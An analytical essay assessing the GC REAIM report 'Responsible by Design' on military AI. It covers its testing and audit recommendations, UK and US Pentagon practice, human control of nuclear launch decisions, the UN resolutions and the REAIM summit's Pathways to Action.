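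"Responsible by Design" recommends that policymakers publish a national strategy for military AI and standards for testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV). It also recommends a shared record of AI incidents and a scheme in which states assess their own readiness and review one another's progress. Most of its other recommendations to policymakers concern international agreements and institutions.

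The report asks companies that make general-purpose AI to create safeguards against its reuse for unlawful purposes or in inappropriate contexts, and to give governments a way to track when it is repurposed for military use. Where secrecy allows, these companies should measure error rates across protected categories as part of a human rights assessment. Developers of military systems should work with end users from early on and test how people may use the product in varied conditions. They should also let every team member ask whether a system is necessary and what the alternatives are.

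An auditor could check many of the recommendations, including those on maps of responsibilities, audit trails, incident channels, published strategies, disposal procedures and checks after major updates. Others are so general that almost any defence ministry could claim to "acknowledge and address complexities" and almost any company could claim to "promote accountability". "Responsible by Design" repeatedly calls for action "in demonstrable and proactive ways" without explaining what would count as a demonstration.

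The commissioners say that thresholds for permitting or prohibiting particular systems and uses are important, but their recommendations don't set any. The army in the example could therefore keep perfect records of a drone whose marks were wrong three-quarters of the time and still argue that it had complied.

A single error limit for all military AI would make little sense, because a mistake in a spare-parts forecast matters much less than one in a gun turret. The commissioners also wanted advice that every state could follow, whatever its starting point. But they could have asked each force to write down its own limits before testing began, so that nobody could choose them afterwards to fit the results. Goussac and Boulanin come closer to this by asking states to tell suppliers publicly what error rates are acceptable, what confidence thresholds apply, and what documents and tests they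 require. Their study is more an extension of the commissioners' approach than an outside check on it, since Goussac had commented on the draft and Boulanin sat on the advisory group.

### Practice in Britain and the United States

Britain's defence ministry already had a system much like the one in recommendation 3. It set out the rules in a 2024 policy, JSP 936, which *Responsible by Design* cites as a guide to audit trails. In response, each part of the ministry nominated a senior officer for responsible AI. The ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025), published a month after the Commission's report, lists 17 organisations with such an officer, from the army to the steelmaker Sheffield Forgemasters. The officers oversee governance and training and submit annual statements with auditable evidence, but they don't test or certify systems. Novel, contentious or higher-risk uses may need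 approval from very senior officials or ministers.

The UK Ministry of Defence is fairly frank about the gaps, describing its work as at a "formative stage". It says that over half of the organisations, but not all, had introduced AI ethics guidance and training. Every officer reported a shortage of qualified people, which the ministry calls the most significant challenge. However, this is the ministry's own summary, and it mentions no system that was delayed, changed or rejected because of the new arrangements. One such case would be better evidence that the officers make a difference than another round of statements.

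In *Artificial Intelligence* (October 2026), the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed a Pentagon programme that also predates the commissioners' work. The Pentagon adopted ethical principles for AI in 2020 and drew up a plan with 64 lines of effort in 2022. By April 2026, 29 were unfinished, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026). The division in charge had filled three of its ten posts by February 2026, and officials thought it unlikely to fill the rest while the Pentagon was restructuring it.

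The auditors also asked ten parts of the Pentagon about one AI use each. Four respondents said no requirements for their system matched the department's responsible AI tenets, EconoTimes reported. Three didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system's outputs after deployment, and four said their offices had not identified operational risks. These are gaps in legal and ethical evaluation, TEVV and risk assessment under the commissioners' scheme.

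The survey's ten cases can't represent the 378 the Pentagon had counted by February 2026. The survey also closed in August 2025, a month before the report was published, so it can't show whether anyone followed the report's advice. It does suggest that even a rich military with years of practice finds the basic steps difficult.

The council meant to coordinate the Pentagon's responsible AI staff also did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. Officials from four components told the auditors that collaboration would have helped with problems they met in that period, according to Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026). A Marine Corps respondent added that responsible AI tools were not available in the classified environment. The Pentagon agreed with the auditors that the council needs a charter and that the division needs staff. GAO had earlier asked the Pentagon to set a timeline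 for defining and identifying its AI workforce, which would make those people easier to train, but that recommendation was still open in September 2025.

In August 2025 the Pentagon also moved its AI office, which had reported to the deputy secretary, under the official in charge of research and engineering. Some analysts warned that this could sideline the work. Andrew Mapes, a senior official in the office, said in Federal News Network's *AI & Data Exchange 2026* (2026) that the change let the office move much faster.

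A new strategy in January 2026 changed what the Pentagon means by responsible AI. According to GAO, the department is now to use models free from supplier usage policies that may limit lawful military applications. The commissioners would agree that suppliers should block unlawful uses, but they also want safeguards against use in "inappropriate contexts", which may be lawful. A company that barred its model from selecting targets could be following their guidance, and the Pentagon could want to avoid that company for the same reason.

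### What buyers can demand

According to Bot Mutiny, an Air Force respondent told the auditors that suppliers' proprietary models lacked transparency about their data, algorithms or other characteristics. This makes several of the five activities difficult, because a force can't audit data it has no right to see. *Industry responsibility in developing military AI* (Khotcholava, 2026), an article for the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, argues that states need a shared framework for responsible industry behaviour because companies make the early design choices.

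Until such a framework exists, the contract is probably a state's best tool. Goussac and Boulanin point out that it determines what the supplier must deliver and prove, and who is accountable for particular failures. They also found it difficult to establish how states that are speeding up procurement apply their commitments to responsible AI, and the UK Ministry of Defence acknowledged a pressing need for more consistent contract terms. If the army in the example bought its drone software without the right to inspect the training data, it might not discover that the data lacked footage of surrendering crews until after the drone had marked such a crew.

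## Nuclear weapons, a permanent forum and the response to the report

Recommendations 2, 4 and 5 concern what governments promise one another or build together. In Recommendation 2, the only core recommendation that calls for new binding law, GC REAIM asks states to agree "at a legally binding level" that the decision to authorise the use of nuclear weapons should remain under human control. But it accepts either an international agreement or "national policy declarations" as the means, and governments often change their policies.

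### When a declaration binds a state

The two parts of the recommendation can be reconciled, because a state can sometimes bind itself by a statement alone. In the leading case, Australia and New Zealand took France to the International Court of Justice in 1973 over its atmospheric nuclear tests in the Pacific. While the cases were pending, the French president and ministers said publicly that the 1974 atmospheric tests would be the last. The court held that these statements bound France because it had made them publicly and intended to be bound, even though no other state had accepted them or offered anything in return.

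In 2006 the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, set out the conditions under which a state's statement legally binds it. The statement must come from someone with the authority to commit the state, such as a president or foreign minister, and its terms must be clear and specific. If there is doubt about what the state promised, lawyers should read the promise narrowly. Once bound, the state can't withdraw arbitrarily. Judges apply this doctrine sparingly. In 1986, for example, a chamber of the International Court of Justice refused to treat a remark Mali's president made to a press agency about a border dispute as a binding promise.

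By these standards, a statement in a defence strategy that humans will stay in control is probably not binding. A foreign minister's statement to the UN that her country accepts a legal obligation to all other states never to delegate the decision would come much closer to being binding. The commissioners could have supplied model wording for such a statement. Without it, a government could publish an ordinary policy and say it had followed recommendation 2.

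### What the nuclear powers have promised

The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT) recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. In a footnote, the commissioners write that all five have already committed themselves, but the two documents they cite cover only four.

The first is a working paper that France, the United Kingdom and the United States submitted to an NPT conference in 2022. The three governments said they would maintain human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear use. The second is a Reuters report that Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither looks much like a binding declaration. The three governments presented their commitment as long-standing policy,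 and Biden and Xi affirmed a shared view two months before Biden left office.

The commissioners cite nothing for Russia, but Soviet history shows why the wording of Recommendation 2 matters. In *The Dead Hand* (2009), the journalist David Hoffman describes how Soviet planners considered a fully automatic system that would retaliate if a first strike killed the leadership. They instead built Perimeter, which left the last step to a few duty officers in a bunker. Recommendation 2 would rule out the fully automatic system, but it is less clear whether it would rule out Perimeter, because it doesn't specify which human must decide or how free that person must be to refuse.

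Recommendation 2 also covers only the authorisation itself. Suppose a president receives a warning that 40 missiles are on their way, generated with 98% confidence by a program that combines satellite and radar data. The president has ten minutes and orders a launch. Even if the missiles never existed, the state has kept its promise, because a human authorised the use of nuclear weapons.

The commissioners warn that an enemy might feed false data to AI in nuclear command systems connected to wider networks, and that fear of a very fast AI-enabled attack could tempt a state to strike first. They also think that processing warning data faster could give leaders more time to decide, which is a reason not to ban AI from early warning. But recommendation 2 includes no safeguards for warning systems, such as requiring a second, independent sensor to confirm an attack. The 2022 working paper is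 broader on this point, since "informing" a decision presumably includes warning.

### The UN vote on nuclear command

A few weeks after the commissioners published their report, the UN took up a broader text, and Egypt thanked Mexico in a committee debate for its leadership in tabling it. The operative paragraph, printed in the NPT Briefing Book's *80th Session of the UN General Assembly* (2026), covers much more than the final order to launch. It demands human control and oversight of nuclear command, control and communications systems, including those that integrate AI, until states eliminate nuclear weapons.

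The General Assembly's disarmament committee approved the draft on 6 November 2025 by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly adopted it on 1 December as resolution 80/23. The vote was 118 to 9, again with 44 abstentions, according to the official record, the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025). A United Nations press summary lists the opponents as Argentina, Burundi, the Central African Republic, North Korea, France, Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. No nuclear-weapon state voted in favour, according to RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026), so China must have abstained.

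France, the United Kingdom and the United States therefore voted against something close to what they had promised in 2022. A government can follow a practice and still object to the Assembly demanding it, especially in a text that treats the weapons as something to eliminate. Such resolutions don't bind states, even when they use the word "demands".

The vote gives some support to the commissioners' narrower wording. Four of the five recognised nuclear powers had already accepted human control over the decision to use the weapons, but none voted for the broader text. A treaty limited to authorisation might therefore be achievable, though it would mostly formalise what these governments say they already do. It would also be very hard to verify, since no nuclear power is likely to let foreign inspectors read its command software.

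Outside analysts disagree somewhat about how much the resolution achieved. RSIS thinks the resolution has established a key platform for talks about the human role in these systems. The Observer Research Foundation's *The UNGA Blueprint on AI in NC3* calls it a cautious move towards reducing risk, limited by rivalry, uneven commitments and the divide between nuclear and non-nuclear states. Both views could be right, since a platform is of limited use if nuclear-armed states don't want to talk there.

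### A permanent dialogue and an expert network

The permanent dialogue in recommendation 4 would begin as a yearly REAIM meeting and later move to an existing secretariat or into the UN system. Working groups could cover subjects such as autonomous weapons, decision support or cyber operations. The commissioners also want participants to rehearse crises together, and to create formal mechanisms if they agree on red lines.

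REAIM has never met yearly. The second summit came 19 months after the first, and the third came 17 months after that. Each summit has depended on a government offering to host it, so even the modest first step would require more commitment than states have shown so far.

The expert network in recommendation 5 would help states that lack their own specialists. A central hub would keep shared collections of definitions, testing standards, national policies and records of AI incidents, and would watch for new risks. The commissioners also support a military counterpart to the UN's new Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose remit excludes military matters. They don't say who would host the network, fund it or choose its members.

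Secrecy would be a bigger obstacle than money. The commissioners mention the International Civil Aviation Organization as a model for promoting standards, but airlines can share the causes of a crash because none of them is trying to make another's planes crash. An air force that discovers its targeting software fails in fog has as much reason to hide the fault from its enemies as to warn its allies. The network could probably collect definitions and test methods easily, but states would be far less willing to share real error rates, which a small state buying the same software would most want to see.

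Outside the five core recommendations, the commissioners also call on states to negotiate a legally binding AI Incidents Agreement. It would aim to prevent accidents and unintended escalation, and would include some transparency about military AI in peacetime. Their model is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, which set rules for encounters between American and Soviet ships and aircraft after a series of accidents in the 1960s. The commissioners attribute its success to its focus on one way an unwanted war could start.

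That is a good argument for an equally narrow agreement on AI, such as one on how uncrewed ships should behave near another country's navy. Crews can see whether a vessel keeps its distance, whether a person or software is steering it. An agreement covering all military AI would lose this advantage, because crews can't see what another navy's targeting software is doing.

### No ban on autonomous weapons

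None of the report's recommendations would prohibit autonomous weapons, in whole or in part. The commissioners note growing support for a "two-tier" approach, which would prohibit some systems and regulate the rest. They also quote a UN advisory body that wanted clear red lines on unlawful uses, including relying on AI to select and engage targets autonomously. But these are other people's proposals. The commissioners themselves only restate the limits in the existing law of war and support further work on autonomous weapons with the UN and the Red Cross.

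The report also says states could "consider" measures ranging from codes of conduct to a framework convention, a treaty that sets general principles and leaves the details to later agreements. But the first step it proposes is to prepare a non-binding framework. Some of the commissioners had long disagreed about a ban, so this was probably the most the whole commission could agree on.

At a launch event in New York on 16 October 2025, Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's High Representative for Disarmament Affairs, credited the report with red lines that included a prohibition on using AI to select and engage targets autonomously (Nakamitsu, 2025, *Remarks at Launch of the First Report of the Global Commission*). She also said it stressed the need to keep AI out of nuclear decision-making, but recommendation 2 would let AI advise the person who decides. A diplomat who relied on the speech could easily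 conclude, wrongly, that the Commission had endorsed a ban.

### REAIM and the UN

Supporters of a separate REAIM track can point out that it covers all military AI, unlike the CCW expert group. REAIM also brings in the engineers and officers who know how the systems work. *Pathways to Action*, the outcome document of the third summit, describes REAIM as a place to "incubate and nurture ideas" that complement other initiatives. For example, several armies and companies could try a common test for targeting software at REAIM, then take the results to the UN.

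The worry about duplication has grown since 2023, because the UN now does much more on military AI. SIPRI's yearbook chapter on 2025 lists REAIM alongside work in the General Assembly and the Security Council. The Secretary-General has also recommended a dialogue much like the one in recommendation 4, as Nakamitsu noted at the launch. A foreign ministry with one or two disarmament diplomats can't follow all these processes properly, and such ministries are often the ones the Commission most wants to help.

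A more serious charge is that REAIM draws effort away from a treaty. A government that dislikes a ban on autonomous weapons can endorse voluntary principles and cite them as proof that it takes the problem seriously. This may happen, but REAIM can't have caused the deadlock in the CCW group, which had met for years before the first summit. Support for action on autonomous weapons hasn't collapsed either. Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* reports a larger majority than any REAIM summit has achieved.

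Moving the dialogue into the UN, as recommendation 4 allows, would reduce the duplication. But REAIM could lose its main advantages if the new forum worked by consensus or gave companies and researchers only a few minutes to speak. The commissioners don't say which rules they would want to keep, although the rules would probably matter more than whether the forum is part of the UN.

### Praise from participants

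Apart from Nakamitsu, the speakers at the New York launch had all written the report, advised on it or represented a government that backed it. According to the UN disarmament office's summary of the event, Giacomo Persi Paoli, a member of the expert advisory group, said responsibility by design had to be a deliberate choice. South Korea's ambassador, Si-jin Song, called for a gradual approach because technology advances faster than policy. Horowitz, one of the commissioners, stressed the need for a binding instrument on nuclear weapons.

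In *UN Global Commission publishes report on AI in the military domain*, Horowitz also discussed the gap between AI safety and military uses of AI. The title, which appears on a website at Horowitz's university, wrongly presents the Commission as a UN body. Like the mistake about a ban on autonomous weapons, this makes the report seem more authoritative than it is.

The Australian Department of Defence (2025) called the report a "world-first" in an article about Lieutenant Colonel Adam Hepworth, an army officer on the advisory group. In the same article, Brigadier James Davis said that the army must use more AI or be at a marked disadvantage, and that Hepworth's work at army headquarters and on the Commission focused on this outcome. The commissioners may not have seen their purpose that way. Davis's remark shows how easily an army can treat advice on responsible use as help with faster adoption.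 Russell had a similar worry in 2023.

Nakamitsu had not worked on the report, so her praise is the closest thing to an outside view. She thought responsibility by design deserved more attention from diplomats and welcomed the guidance on the full lifecycle. Her praise carries less weight because she was a guest at the launch, where speakers rarely criticise their hosts, and because she got an important point wrong. She also said that the report's real value would depend on the actions it inspired, which is a fairer test than anything said about it in its first month.

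### What governments took up

The Netherlands used the launch to promote a follow-up to the 2024 UN resolution on military AI. The disarmament committee approved the follow-up on 6 November 2025 by 166 votes to 5, with five abstentions, the Arms Control Association reported, and it became General Assembly resolution 80/58. Russia and the United States voted against it, although the United States had supported the 2024 version.

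Spain hosted the postponed third REAIM summit in A Coruña in February 2026. The commissioners had hoped it would produce a "Plan for Action". Governments instead produced *Pathways to Action*, which is also non-binding. Reuters reported that 35 of the 85 countries attending endorsed it, and that the United States and China did not. About 60 countries, including the United States, had endorsed each of the two earlier texts.

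Yasmin Afina, a UN researcher who had advised the Commission, told Reuters that some governments were uncomfortable endorsing more concrete policies. Their discomfort may explain part of the fall. The American vote against resolution 80/58 suggests that the United States had also become less enthusiastic about the whole subject, regardless of what the summit text contained.

In *Pathways to Action*, the endorsing governments "take note of" the Commission's report and its recommendations, which is about the weakest acknowledgement diplomats can give. The UN General Assembly agreed in 2001 that "takes note of" expresses neither approval nor disapproval. The summit wasn't bound by UN usage, but many of the same diplomats work in both settings. The governments were slightly more positive in singling out the report's emphasis on responsibility by design, risk-based governance and oversight.

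The operative paragraphs are better evidence of influence. The table compares them with the Commission's main proposals.

| GC REAIM's proposal | What *Pathways to Action* contains |
|---|---|
| Responsibility by design | An invitation to states, companies and others to develop and promote it |
| Rigorous testing (TEVV) | Testing requirements in policy, doctrine and procurement, with certification "where appropriate" |
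| Audit trails and incident reporting | Both |
| Binding commitment on human control of nuclear use | Nothing |
| Permanent dialogue | Nothing beyond future REAIM summits |
| Central expert network | Regional centres, knowledge-sharing hubs and directories of contacts |
| Binding AI Incidents Agreement | Voluntary confidence-building, including possible crisis-communication arrangements |

Governments kept most of the recommendations that each can carry out alone and dropped or softened those that would bind them to one another. Some of the overlap may also have other sources, since armed forces were testing systems and keeping records long before the Commission existed. The phrase "responsible by design" is the clearest sign of the Commission's influence, but the summit's version refers to integrating "principles of responsible use" and leaves out the institutions that use the systems.

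*Pathways to Action* is more practical than the report in that it links each system to the defined uses for which it has been tested and validated. It also encourages each government to name a senior official for responsible AI, as Britain's defence ministry had already done in its own organisations.

The endorsing governments ask future REAIM hosts to strengthen links with industry, but *Pathways to Action* does not name the next host or set a date for another summit.
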